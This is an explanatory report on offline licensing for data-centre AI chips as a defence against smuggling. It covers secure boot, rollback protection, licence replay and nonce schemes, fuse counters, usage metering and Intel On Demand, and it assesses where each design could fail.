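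One bad release can therefore permanently unlock every chip whose counter is low enough to accept it. Chips that leave the factory later, with the counter at 3, are safe from that mistake. Petrie concludes that makers should test each version thoroughly before release. This is a stricter standard than for ordinary software, where a company can fix a bug after release and expect most customers to want the fix.

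Raising the counter quickly has its own risk, because the step is permanent. If version 3 crashes during long training runs, owners cannot return to version 2 while they wait for version 4. The maker might let customers try version 3 for a few weeks before raising the counter, but version 2 would keep working during that time. The number of increases is also limited. If each one uses a fuse, 32 fuses allow only 32 increases, so the maker would have to save them for releases that fix security flaws.

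Nvidia itself once released software that removed a restriction on its products. In 2021 it limited cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards so that more of them would go to gamers. The first, the RTX 3060, ran at about half speed when it detected Ethereum mining. That March, Nvidia released a test version of its driver, the software through which a computer operates the card, which removed the limit on some RTX 3060s. Nvidia said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development. It withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it still had their copies.

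Nobody had to steal a key or forge a signature to remove the limit. The case differs from offline licensing in that the driver runs on the host computer, not on the card, and the limiter had to recognise one kind of work among many, which Petrie thinks is probably harder than checking a licence. But a chipmaker could make the same mistake with licensing firmware, and the customers that licensing is supposed to stop are the most likely to keep the faulty release.

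### What Nvidia documents about its chips

Nvidia says its data-centre GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100, and that the next two generations added revocation of old firmware and defences against deliberately induced electrical faults. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, added measured boot and a root of trust on the GPU itself. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that Hopper and the later Blackwell GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

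The public case for offline licensing on the H100 rests on a short passage in a product brief. In that brief, NVIDIA (2024) describes the CEC, a component of the H100 NVL, which is a plug-in card version of the chip. The CEC checks the card's firmware memory before the GPU is allowed to start from it. It also provides rollback protection and key revocation, and can recover from damaged firmware and support remote attestation.

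Petrie infers from this passage that a chip must store the minimum firmware version in memory the owner cannot rewrite if it is to refuse old firmware, and that a licensing scheme needs the same kind of memory to record used licences. The inference is reasonable, but the brief does not cover how much of this memory is free, how many times the minimum version can rise or who may raise it.

It is also unclear whether the minimum version is stored in the GPU or in the CEC, which is a separate part. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of the H100's security by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, identifies the CEC as a controller made by Microchip. If the minimum version is stored there, a record of used licences might have to be stored there too, and the owner could try to interfere with the controller's connection to the GPU or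 replace the controller.

*How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled* dismisses claims that secure boot can withstand physical attack, because an attacker can remove the chip with the burned key and fit a blank one. This objection is weak when the key is inside the GPU. The blank replacement would itself have to be an AI chip, and a smuggler who could get unlocked AI chips would not need to replace anything. The objection is stronger when the key is in an inexpensive controller beside the GPU. However, Gu and colleagues report that on the H100 both the controller (the CEC) and the GPU's own boot ROM check the first firmware.

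The rest of the start-up process is better documented. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, written for developers of an open-source driver, describes it for Hopper and Blackwell. The Foundation Security Processor is a small processor inside the GPU that starts from boot ROM when the power comes on. After it finishes its own secure boot, the driver on the host computer sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a 384-bit hash, an RSA public key and a signature. The processor verifies the signature and starts that firmware, which then verifies and starts a larger program called the resource manager. Gu and colleagues, who traced the same sequence on an H100, describe the resource manager's processor as the GPU's control plane, which sets up the GPU and manages its resources.

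A designer adding a licence check to this sequence would need to know more about two steps. The first is how the security processor verifies the public key. The key arrives in the same message as the code, so if the processor accepted any key, an owner could sign their own code and send the matching key. The processor presumably compares the key with a fixed value in ROM or fuses, but the kernel documentation does not identify that value.

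The second is rollback protection for the resource manager. This program usually comes with the driver, and the host computer supplies it at each start, so the owner chooses which version to offer. The product brief describes rollback protection for the firmware memory on the card. If Nvidia put the licence check in the resource manager, the chip would need a minimum version for that program too, and the kernel documentation does not mention one. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that Nvidia's confidential computing mode should resist. That mode protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. The customer can also see from the attestation report that firmware is out of date and refuse to use the GPU, but this does not stop an owner who prefers the old version from running it.

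Nvidia has published at least one minimum firmware version. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, systems that use Nvidia's secure AI features with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support downgrading to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean that the hardware blocks the older firmware, as licensing would require, or only that Nvidia does not offer help with it.

Accounts of how Blackwell boots also differ. According to the kernel documentation, a second security processor, SEC2, has no part in booting Hopper or Blackwell. Gu and colleagues found code in Nvidia's driver suggesting that, from Blackwell onwards, the resource manager's processor can also start through SEC2. Both could be right if Blackwell products can start in more than one way. An auditor would have to settle the question, because an owner could avoid a licence check that covered only one of two routes.

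Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of this from driver code, patents and experiments, since most of the firmware is closed. Nvidia designed these protections mainly to keep customers' data safe, and treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope for its confidential mode. O'Gara and colleagues list whether existing secure boot is suitable for licensing as an open research question. The public evidence shows that Nvidia's recent chips check signatures when they start, but not that this check would stop a determined owner.

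### Tying the licence to current firmware

An owner can still decline an update on a chip with secure boot and rollback protection. The security module that CNAS proposed in January 2024 would block any chip whose firmware or required licence was out of date, so when the maker fixed a flaw, owners would have to install the new version to keep their chips running.

An offline chip cannot check whether newer firmware exists, but the issuer could put that information in the licence. Suppose a chip is running version 2 and the maker has released version 3. The next licence could include the line "minimum firmware: 3". The module would verify the licence, detect that the firmware was too old, and keep the computing units off until the owner installed version 3. It would then raise the counter so that version 2 could never run again. This needs no network connection, because the owner has to load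 a new licence anyway.

Whether this works against a smuggler depends on where the flaw is. If the flaw is in the chip's main firmware and the module checks licences separately, the smuggler still needs a new licence and cannot use it without the repair. If the flaw is in the module's own licence check, the smuggler no longer needs licences from the issuer, so a condition in them has no effect. This is a good reason to keep the module small and separate from the rest of the firmware, because it would have less code to get wrong and most of the chip's bugs would be outside it.

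Apple's Secure Enclave, which CNAS (2024) calls highly reliable, shows that a company can sell a security module in very large numbers, though most of Apple's customers want the protection. CNAS estimated that leading chipmakers could build the module it proposes in 18 months to four years, since current AI chips already have some of the components. It expected tamper resistance to be the hardest part. It suggested that, in the meantime, makers use firmware updates to put an early form of the licence on chips going to countries with a high risk of diversion.

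Compulsory updates would also give the maker more power over chips it has already sold. *How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled* objects that, under ordinary secure boot, a vendor who holds the only signing key keeps control of a product someone else owns. With the CNAS module, the owner could not stay on an old version to avoid a new restriction or a faulty update. A data centre with thousands of chips would normally test new firmware on a few machines first, so the issuer would have to allow time for testing before requiring the new version.

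### What secure boot does not cover

Secure boot verifies who signed the code but doesn't check it for bugs. If signed firmware has a bug, an owner may be able to take control of it after start-up by sending it carefully chosen input. A restart would remove the owner's code, but the owner could repeat the attack each time. The amount of input a program accepts is a rough guide to this risk. Gu and colleagues identified 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the H100's resource manager. A licence check inside the resource manager would share memory with the code that handles these commands, so a bug in any of that code could put the check at risk. A separate processor that accepted only licences would be much easier to test.

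An owner may also be able to change how the chip behaves without changing its firmware. A GPU has many control registers, small memory cells that hold its settings and status. In the H100's ordinary mode, according to Gu and colleagues, an administrator of the host computer can freely read and change them. To see how far confidential mode restricts this access, they tried to read every position in the GPU's 16-megabyte register space, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the positions returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. If the host could write to the register that held the meter or the switch for the computing units, the owner could reset the meter or turn the chip on while genuine firmware was running.

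Confidential mode is optional, which is reasonable for protecting customers' data but would not work for licensing. The Linux kernel documentation describes settings, including the one for confidential mode, that someone can change through the security processor without new firmware. A licensed chip would need to block access to its licensing registers in every mode and have no setting that turns off the licence check.

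Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia disables the GPU's debug port in confidential mode. For licensing, the port would also have to stay disabled in ordinary mode.

The most damaging failure would be the theft of the maker's signing key, because secure boot would then accept the thief's firmware as genuine. Rollback protection would not help, because the thief could give the firmware a version number above the current minimum. Petrie adds that an attacker may not need to steal anything, since an employee of the chipmaker could hide a weakness in an official release or sign a modified version. Only a check that could not be removed with the maker's signature alone, such as one built into the circuits or stored in ROM, would still work after either attack.

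## Checking a licence and preventing its reuse

Once a chip is running genuine firmware, that firmware must check each licence before accepting it. A valid signature proves that the issuer wrote the licence, but not that it was meant for this chip or that the chip has not already used it. An owner cannot forge a licence without the issuer's private key, so the easiest remaining attack is to reuse a genuine one, either by copying it to other chips or by loading it again when it runs out.

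Petrie's 2024 design is a firmware check meant to stop both. O'Gara and colleagues draw on it for their list of attacks on licences.

### What the chip checks

In Petrie's design, a licence contains a device ID, a licence ID, an allowance in clock cycles and a signature. The chip accepts the licence only if all four pass a test.

| Part of the licence | Test | Misuse it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | Equals the chip's own ID | Copying one licence to many chips |
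| Licence ID | Higher than any ID the chip has used before | Using one licence repeatedly |
| Allowance | A reasonable number, for instance not negative | Gaining an absurd amount of use |
| Signature | Fits the other three parts and the issuer's public key | Forging a licence or editing a genuine one |

Petrie lists the signature test last. The order does not affect which licences pass, but a cautious designer would run this test first so that the rest of the code handles only data that the issuer wrote.

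A smuggler who could give 2,400 chips the same ID could defeat the device ID test by loading one licence on all of them, because each chip checks only its own record of used licences. Petrie therefore wants each chip to have a unique ID that is very difficult to modify. A chip that left the factory without one could generate a random number as its ID and keep it in secure memory. The owner must be able to read the ID to apply for a licence.

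If licences are numbered in increasing order, the chip needs to store only the highest number it has used, not a list of every licence. It must then accept only licences with a higher number than the stored one. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any licence ID lower than the last one used. Taken literally, that rule would allow the last licence to be reused indefinitely, because its ID equals the stored number. Owners must also load licences in order, because a chip that has used licence 10 will never accept licence 9.

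The allowance test guards against mistakes by the issuer, who signed the number, and against programs interpreting the same bits differently. In a 64-bit field, the bits that one program reads as −1 are read by another as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would take about 344 years to use that many cycles. Petrie's only example of an unreasonable allowance is a negative one, but a fixed maximum would also make sense, because the issuer cannot revoke a licence that an offline chip has accepted.

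### From start-up to expiry

Suppose chip 4127 has used licences 1 to 8, and its memory holds licences 9 and 10. Each allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, as in Petrie's sample licence.

After secure boot, the chip searches its memory for a valid, unused licence and finds licence 9, which passes all four tests. It records 9 as the highest licence ID used, adds 10¹⁵ to its meter and allows work to begin. The meter then falls by one with each clock cycle. At 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), the licence lasts about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

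When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. It finds licence 10 and runs for another 6.8 days. When that licence runs out and none remain, the chip sends an error message requesting more and performs no computation until a valid one arrives. Petrie recommends storing several licences on the chip so that it does not have to wait for each new one. This is particularly useful in AI training, where thousands of chips work on one task and a single stopped chip can delay the others.

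The chip records the licence before it adds the allowance. If it added the allowance first, an owner who could block the recording step would get the allowance and still have the licence to use again. A small drawback is that an honest owner loses a licence if the power fails between the two steps. The chip should also read the record back before it allows any work, in case the write failed.

Owners lose much more when a chip loses power in normal use, because the meter's balance disappears. If chip 4127 loses power two days into licence 9, the remaining 4.8 days are lost, and the chip starts again on licence 10. A power cut at a random moment would waste half a licence on average, or 3.4 days.

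Petrie accepts this loss for security. If the chip saved its balance in memory that the owner could rewrite, the owner could copy a nearly full balance and restore it whenever it ran low, so one licence would last forever. Saving the balance securely requires memory that the chip can change but the owner cannot.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss how such memory might work. Flash keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip cannot use it to record every cycle. The chip could instead save its count once an hour and carry a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the final value when the power fails. Designers would have to allow for owners who deliberately cut the power during a write. A simpler version has no capacitor and adds a fixed amount to the count of past use at every start. If the chip saved its count hourly and added an hour at each start, an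 honest owner would lose at most an hour per power cut instead of several days.

### Recording used licences

The licences can be stored in any memory, because the signature reveals any change to them. The record of which licences the chip has used needs much better protection.

Ordinary flash memory does not stop the owner from restoring an old record of which licences have been used. Suppose chip 4127 stores the number of its last used licence, 8, in flash on the circuit board. The owner copies the contents of the flash, runs licence 9 to the end and writes the old copy back. The record is 8 again, so the chip accepts licence 9 a second time. Signing the record would not help, because the old copy would still have a valid signature. Once someone had worked out how to access the flash on one board, the same method would work on every board of that design, which is known as a class break.

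Petrie considers counting licences in fuses significantly more secure. The chip blows one fuse for each licence, and the number of blown fuses gives the highest licence ID used. Rollback protection already relies on the same kind of one-way counter. An attacker who could reset such a counter could probably roll the chip back to firmware without a licence check, so using fuses for licences adds little new risk.

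The small number of spare fuses, which Petrie put at tens or hundreds of bits, limits how many licences a chip can record. Over five years (1,825 days), 100 spare bits allow one licence every 18 days, and 10 bits allow one every six months. Licences of 10¹⁵ cycles, which last 6.8 days each, would need 268 bits, and daily licences would need 1,825. A more efficient encoding would not help, because the chip has to blow at least one fuse to record each new licence.

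These figures assume that the chip never loses power before a licence runs out. In Petrie's basic design, every restart abandons the current licence and uses another fuse. A chip that restarted once a week would use up 100 fuses in less than two years and could then never accept another licence. Firmware updates may need some of the same fuses. If the maker reserved 32 of the 100 for raising the minimum firmware version, the other 68 would allow one licence every 27 days. An owner with an unreliable power supply could end up with a permanently locked chip without breaking any rule. Before putting a fuse counter on existing chips, a maker would need to know how often data centres restart them.

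Fuse counters suit air-gapped sites well. Each chip's ID has to leave the site once, and after that the owner only has to bring licences in. The owner can carry in several at a time on a disk, a delivery method that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also suggests. After a power cut, each chip moves on to its next saved licence without contacting anyone.

### Licences that answer a fresh request

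Petrie's 2024 paper suggests a different method for chips with no secure memory to spare. When the chip starts, it generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and puts it in a request. The owner passes the request to the issuer, who signs it and sends it back. The chip accepts a licence only if it contains the current nonce. It does not need to keep a record of old licences, because each contains an old nonce. If the owner cuts the power, the chip generates a new nonce at the next start.

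Petrie's 2025 off-switch uses this as its main method, and each of its thousands of security blocks generates its own 128-bit nonce. If a block by chance generates a nonce that the issuer has already approved, anyone who kept the old licence could reuse it.

A footnote to the paper estimates the chance that a new nonce matches an old one. It assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years, and gives the total as 36 × 10¹² licences. Those inputs multiply to about 3.7 × 10¹², a tenth as many. The larger figure would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses to estimate how much of the chip the design would take up. A 128-bit nonce has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so with the smaller total the chance of a match is about 1 in 10²⁶, not 1 in 10²⁵ as the paper states.

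Petrie's conclusion still holds after the correction. An attacker who had collected every one of those licences and could draw a billion nonces a second would wait about three billion years for a match, and that match would unlock one block once. With a shorter, 64-bit nonce, the attacker would need only about five million draws, which would take 14 hours at a hundred draws a second.

The estimate also assumes that the nonces are truly random. An owner controls the chip's power supply and temperature, and may try to use them to make the random number generator repeat itself. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness. Some blocks could instead make each nonce from the block's ID and a count of the licences it has used, with no generator. The count would be stored in antifuses, and Petrie estimates that daily licences over five years would use about 2,000 antifuses in each of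 these blocks. If an attacker disabled the high voltage that writes to the antifuses, the count would stay the same and the last licence would work again. The block should therefore confirm that the count has gone up before it allows more work.

A random nonce does not show which chip it came from. Suppose a company has 100 approved chips in its data centre and has secretly sent another 100 abroad. It could submit the diverted chips' nonces as those of the approved chips, and the licences would work on the diverted chips. The company could not run more chips than it had licences for, but it could choose which ones to run. Including the device ID in the licence along with the nonce prevents this. A licence with a diverted chip's nonce and an approved chip's ID would work on neither chip, because each chip checks both values.

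This method is harder to use at air-gapped sites, because data has to leave the site for every licence. A firmware check would need to send out only one 16-byte nonce per chip. Petrie estimates that thousands of security blocks would send out about 10 kilobytes, and notes that this may raise fears of leaks. The fear is reasonable, because random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a guard inspecting the outgoing disk could not tell whether some of the "nonces" contained stolen secrets.

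Restarts are also more disruptive. After a power cut at an air-gapped site with 10,000 chips, staff would have to carry 10,000 requests off the site and bring back the answers before all the chips could resume work. At a connected site, software could do this quickly if the issuer's server automatically signed requests from approved chips, as Petrie suggests, but the chips would then need that server to be available after every restart.

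### A licence without a signature

Nonces also allow licences with no signature. Petrie suggests using such licences in some of the security blocks, in case someone breaks the signature scheme. Each of these blocks would hold 10,000 secret bits, and the issuer would have a copy. The nonce selects 50 of the bits, and the licence has to state their values. An old licence won't work with a new nonce, because the new nonce selects a different 50.

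However, each licence reveals up to 50 of the secret bits to the owner. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, one a month plus some extra for restarts. The owner would then know up to 5,000 bits, half of the secret, and a new request would typically include 25 bits the owner did not know. Trying every combination of those would take 2²⁵ attempts (about 34 million), or roughly a year at one attempt a second.

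This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the number of unknown bits varies from one request to the next. Suppose the block draws a new nonce after each wrong answer. For each of the 50 bits, the attacker has an even chance of knowing the value and otherwise guesses correctly half the time, so the chance of getting it right is three-quarters. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. Petrie proposes a one-second delay for drawing a nonce and another for checking the answer. With both delays, the attacker would need about six weeks on average, not a year, to obtain a month's use of one block. Doubling the secret to 20,000 bits would raise the average to about a thousand years. The idea is sound but needs more memory than the paper allows for.

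### Licence length and saved licences

Shorter licences allow a faster cut-off but create more work. The table shows the effect of licence length for chips that run continuously at 1.7 GHz.

| Length of licence | Licences per chip in five years | Average loss in a power cut | Renewals per day for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,825 | 12 hours | 10,000 |
| 6.8 days (10¹⁵ cycles) | 268 | 3.4 days | 1,470 |
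| 18 days | 100 | 9 days | 550 |
| 6 months | 10 | 3 months | 55 |

Very short licences would also make chips vulnerable to network failures. With one-day licences and none in reserve, a two-day outage would stop every chip at a site. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences long enough (several days, for instance) for the owner and issuer to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or storage devices carried by hand.

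O'Gara and colleagues leave open how long a licence should last, which depends on what the issuer wants to stop. Investigators can need years to expose a smuggler's shell company, so it makes little difference whether the chips stop a day or a week after that. Petrie also wants regulators to be able to withhold licences if an AI system shows very dangerous capabilities. A week could then be too long, and six months would make the power almost useless.

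Saved licences can keep a chip running for much longer than one licence lasts after its owner stops receiving new ones. If an issuer sends three months' supply at once to save work, a chip diverted the next day would run for three months. An owner can also build up a reserve slowly. Someone who ran a chip half the time but applied for a full supply would have about 27 spare licences of 10¹⁵ cycles after a year, enough for another six months of continuous use.

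An honest owner loses part of a licence each time a power cut restarts the chip, so an issuer would probably replace the lost part. A dishonest owner could then get extra licences by reporting power cuts that never happened.

Ordinary digital certificates deal with this problem by including an expiry date. An offline chip can rely on an expiry date only if it has a clock that its owner cannot change. O'Gara and colleagues include real-time clocks among the components that hardware controls might use. But a clock needs power even when the chip is off, so an owner might stop it by cutting that power.

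Petrie's answer is for the regulator to require a signed report from the chip, showing that it has used its earlier licences, before issuing more. If chip 4127 reported that the highest licence it had used was 9, and the regulator had already sent licences up to 14, the owner would still have five unused and could wait for more. The report would also expose invented power cuts, because a real power cut makes the chip move on to a new licence. The drawback is that the chip needs a secret key to sign the report.

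Nonces limit stockpiling without relying on a secret. If the chip holds only one nonce at a time, the owner can have at most one unused licence for it. The owner could still build up a large balance on the meter by loading each licence on arrival and immediately requesting the next. The designer could cap that balance, and it is lost at power-off in any case.

This would have made a difference in the Malaysian smuggling case, because moving a chip to another country normally means unplugging it. With nonces, the 2,400 chips would have arrived in China unable to compute. To make them work, the shell company would have had to pass on a new request for every chip and persuade the issuer that the chip was still in Malaysia.

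A regulator could choose the method according to risk. Nonces suit connected data centres in countries where diversion is likely. Stored licences and a fuse counter suit air-gapped sites that the regulator already trusts or can inspect.

### Intel On Demand

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. According to TechSpot, Intel announced it in 2021 under the name Software Defined Silicon. It covered some fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could pay once to unlock a function permanently or pay according to use.

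The processors worked without a licence, but some built-in extras, useful though many customers could do without them, needed one. Intel's overview lists circuits that move data, balance work between processor cores, and speed up encryption and compression, as well as a security upgrade and a feature for managing storage drives.

Lenovo's *Enabling Intel On Demand Features* describes how a licence reached the processor. The customer ordered a feature and received an authorisation code by email. They read the processor's unique number and entered it on Lenovo's website with the code and the server's serial number. The site generated an activation key, which the customer downloaded, installed with Lenovo's management software and activated by switching the server off and on. The processor did not have to contact Intel, so the procedure was close to the one Petrie proposes for an air-gapped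 chip.

According to the Linux kernel (2022) documentation for On Demand, software on the server first wrote a key certificate to permanent memory belonging to the processor's On Demand hardware, and then wrote the licence. The hardware used the certificate to verify the licence and changed the processor's configuration only if the check succeeded.

The stored data resembles Petrie's licence. According to Intel (2022), the memory holds a 384-bit hash of the key that verifies licences and a count of licences that "always goes up". Each licence contains a 64-bit ID, the processor's number, a code showing whether use is one-time or metered, and a list of the functions to unlock. The processor could also produce a signed report on this memory, so an outsider could confirm which licences it held.

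Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* shows that the system tested for some of the same misuses. It had error messages for an activation key meant for a different processor and for a licence the processor already had, as well as one for full licence memory. Intel's documentation also describes warnings when the memory has used 50%, 75% and 90% of the updates it can take. Those limits may be generous for a customer who buys a few features, but a chip that needed a licence every week would use up its updates much faster.

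On Demand provides little evidence about replay protection. Unlike offline licences for AI chips, its one-time licences have no allowance to run out, so a customer gains nothing by loading one twice. The metered licences had counters, but these recorded how long the customer had used each function, and Intel's documentation does not describe any limit at which the function would stop.

Intel appears to have dropped the scheme. It archived the public On Demand repository in November 2025 and removed most of the related documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 processors also lack the feature. Both articles point to customers' dislike of paying to unlock hardware they had already bought, and neither mentions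 a security failure.

Customers with permanent licences can keep using the functions they paid for. But with offline licensing, if the issuer closed down or lost its signing keys, every chip would stop working once its current licence and any saved ones ran out. Buyers would reasonably want to know who would take over the issuer's work before they spent billions of dollars on such chips.

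## Metering use and stopping the chip

A chip can check every licence correctly and still run without permission. If its meter misses nine cycles in ten, a licence meant to last 6.8 days lasts 68. If the meter is accurate but the computing units keep working after it reaches zero, the licence sets no limit on use. The licence's signature prevents neither failure, because the owner has not altered the licence.

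### What to count

O'Gara and colleagues adapt a table from the RAND paper to list what can be learned about a chip's work from different counts. The table below draws on their list and adds the main drawback of using each count to limit use.

| Measure | What it reveals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the holder has had the licence | Needs a clock the owner cannot stop |
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has been running | Idle and busy cycles count the same |
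| Arithmetic operations | Matrix multiplication, the bulk of AI work | Operations differ in size and precision |
| Memory traffic | Movement of a model's weights, intermediate results and training data | Depends on how well a program reuses data already on the chip |
| Traffic between chips | A job spread over several chips | Low for work that fits on one chip |
| Traffic with the host computer | Loading of training data and saving of models | Says little about the work in between |
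| Energy | How hard the chip is working | Energy per operation varies |

Petrie's 2024 paper argues for counting clock cycles, which every AI chip can do. Cycles are the closest measure of time in use, and time in use is a simple basis for a rule. The chip probably also has several clocks, so one count can be used to check another. Finer measures would add nothing, because Petrie wants only to turn chips on or off.

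Metering by cycles also works well when the clock speed changes. If an owner halves the speed, a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles lasts twice as long but doesn't allow any more work in total.

Cycles are less useful for measuring how much AI work a chip has done. O'Gara and colleagues call them an effective proxy for the number of operations used in training, but Nvidia's figures suggest that the proxy is rough. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report that training on a group of the company's large clusters averaged about 20% of the maximum arithmetic rate over two weeks, although figures were available for only about a fifth of workloads. They give 35–50% as the healthy range. A cluster at 50% would do about two and a half times as much arithmetic under the same licence as one at 20%. That difference would matter if a licence were meant to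 limit the size of an AI model, though it hardly matters for keeping chips from smugglers.

Enforcing a limit of that kind would require counting the chip's arithmetic. Pedersen and colleagues estimate the amount from two counters that Nvidia GPUs already have. One measures the share of cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, are busy, and the other measures the clock speed. If the tensor cores are busy for half the cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, the chip is doing about 40% of the arithmetic it could do. In controlled tests, after a correction for padding in the matrices, the estimate came within two percentage points of the figure calculated from the work itself.

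Software's own count can be much less accurate. In one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% of the maximum rate when the hardware counters showed 26%, because its formula did not fit the model. The error was unintentional, so a regulator could not rely on such reports even from honest owners.

A hardware meter still needs a definition of one operation. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). A meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss the integer work. A meter on the tensor cores alone would miss arithmetic elsewhere on the chip. This gap is smaller because the other units on an H100 do a sixteenth as many operations per cycle, so an owner who moved work there to avoid the meter would lose most of the chip's speed.

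Energy is a poor limit by itself because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. On A100s, Kimpson and colleagues' worst-case bound was 1.16, which means that an inspector with only a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format.) But every operation uses some energy, and an inspector can measure it on the power cable without trusting the chip, so it can help to expose a usage meter that reads idle while the chip draws full power.

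### Three kinds of meter

Most of these counts already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 has performance counters for arithmetic, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over its external links. It also compares three ways to build a meter that a regulator could rely on.

The cheapest option is to reuse those counters and add logic that enforces a maximum set by the licence. Ansari judges this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and their designers meant them for debugging. O'Gara and colleagues add that users can directly control and reset them. Engineers need to reset the counters when testing how fast code runs, but an owner who can reset a licence meter can keep using the chip past the licensed maximum.

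Ansari's ranking is a judgement based on published designs, and nobody has tested the three against each other. It is still convincing, because an administrator can freely change the H100's control registers in ordinary mode. The counters may be accurate, and a maker could protect them better by letting only signed firmware reset them. But Kimpson and colleagues write that tamper-resistant ways of reading them do not yet exist.

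The second option is a separate guarantee processor, which sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitors the chip's instructions and data. One enclosure is easier to protect than circuits spread over a whole chip, but an attacker who compromises the processor defeats the entire check. All the chip's incoming and outgoing data would also pass through the processor, and Ansari found no published work on how much this would slow the chip.

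The third is Petrie's 2025 design, in which thousands of small circuit blocks each keep their own meter. The design is strong because an attacker has to defeat most of them. Ansari objects that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single protected boundary around them. Counting operations is also a practical problem. Each block subtracts one from its allowance for every operation it performs, but a block that adds numbers in a busy part of the chip could perform far more operations than one that routes occasional messages. With equal allowances, the busy block would run out first and spoil the chip's results. The issuer would have to give every block enough for the busiest one, or the blocks would have to count cycles instead of operations.

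Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors where more assurance is needed. Smuggling calls for guarantee processors, because the holder of the chip is hostile from the start. However, Ansari says all on-chip metering still needs research and development. Chips already in data centres have only their existing counters, so a firmware version of offline licensing would start with the weakest kind of meter.

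### Redundant meters and frequent checks

An owner might tamper with the wires that carry a meter's signal. Petrie's 2024 paper concedes that this is hard to prevent in general but suggests taking several readings and checking that they agree.

Suppose a chip has two cycle counters, driven by separate clocks of the same speed. After an hour at 1.7 GHz, each should have gone up by about 6.1 trillion. If one has gone up by only 3 trillion, the chip can detect that at least one reading is wrong. The clocks have to be separate because two counters on one clock would still agree if the owner slowed that clock down. Petrie's 2025 paper similarly recommends several redundant counters inside each block where possible, so that a single circuit edit does not unlock it.

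Petrie argues that the defence works only if a failed check has a destructive result, such as the loss of the remaining allowance. Otherwise the owner could try again. But an honest owner would suffer the same loss after a false alarm, and some disagreement between readings is normal. Pedersen and colleagues found that a GPU's clock can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second, while the reported speed is only a snapshot. A check that compared snapshots would often find a mismatch without any tampering, so it would be safer to compare totals built up over several minutes. If the difference was small, the chip could deduct the higher reading from the allowance and keep running. It would discard the allowance only if the difference was too large to be noise.

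The chip also has to keep comparing the meter with the allowance. Checking once an hour would be often enough, since the chip could then overrun by at most an hour, or 0.6% of a 6.8-day licence. The greater danger is that the checks stop. If firmware turns on the computing units and then checks the meter on a timer, an owner who can freeze that firmware can keep the units running indefinitely.

Petrie proposes tying the check to an operation that happens frequently and is hard to disable. An owner could easily avoid a check at the start of each program by running one program that never ended, but a check on data movement is harder to avoid because a chip cannot do useful work for long without moving data. The 2025 design goes further by having each block do part of the chip's ordinary work. Freezing or destroying a block also stops that work, so the owner gains nothing by interfering with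 it. A design with a central meter could get part of this benefit by making the computing units wait for a fresh permission signal every second, instead of running until they receive an order to stop.

### Halting, slowing or removing a function

The simplest response to an empty meter is to halt the chip completely. A smuggler then cannot use the chip at all, but an honest owner also cannot run diagnostics or finish saving a job.

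The RAND version of offline licensing, as Ansari describes it, would cut the chip to 1% of its performance. At that speed, the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case would have had the computing power of about 24 working ones. For export control, this is nearly as good as stopping the chips, and an honest owner could still use a slowed chip to find out what had gone wrong. Slowing a chip instead of stopping it would not help a large training run, because one chip at 1% speed could hold back the others almost as badly as a stopped chip. A slowed chip might also be harder to notice than a stopped one.

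Nvidia already sells software that lets several virtual machines (simulated computers) share one GPU and restricts unlicensed machines in stages. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a machine without a licence starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs, run more slowly. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working. The scheme shows that customers will accept a licence with gradual penalties, but it relies on software and a licence server, so it doesn't show that the penalties would work against someone with physical control of the chip.

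The remaining option is to disable one capability, such as the fast links between chips. This would hamper large training runs but let each chip keep working alone. It might suit a regulator concerned only with the largest models, but it would be a weak penalty for smuggling, since the buyer could still run smaller models or rent the chips out individually. It may also become less effective at hampering training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites research from Google DeepMind in which training across separate groups of chips needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

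### When a chip stops by mistake

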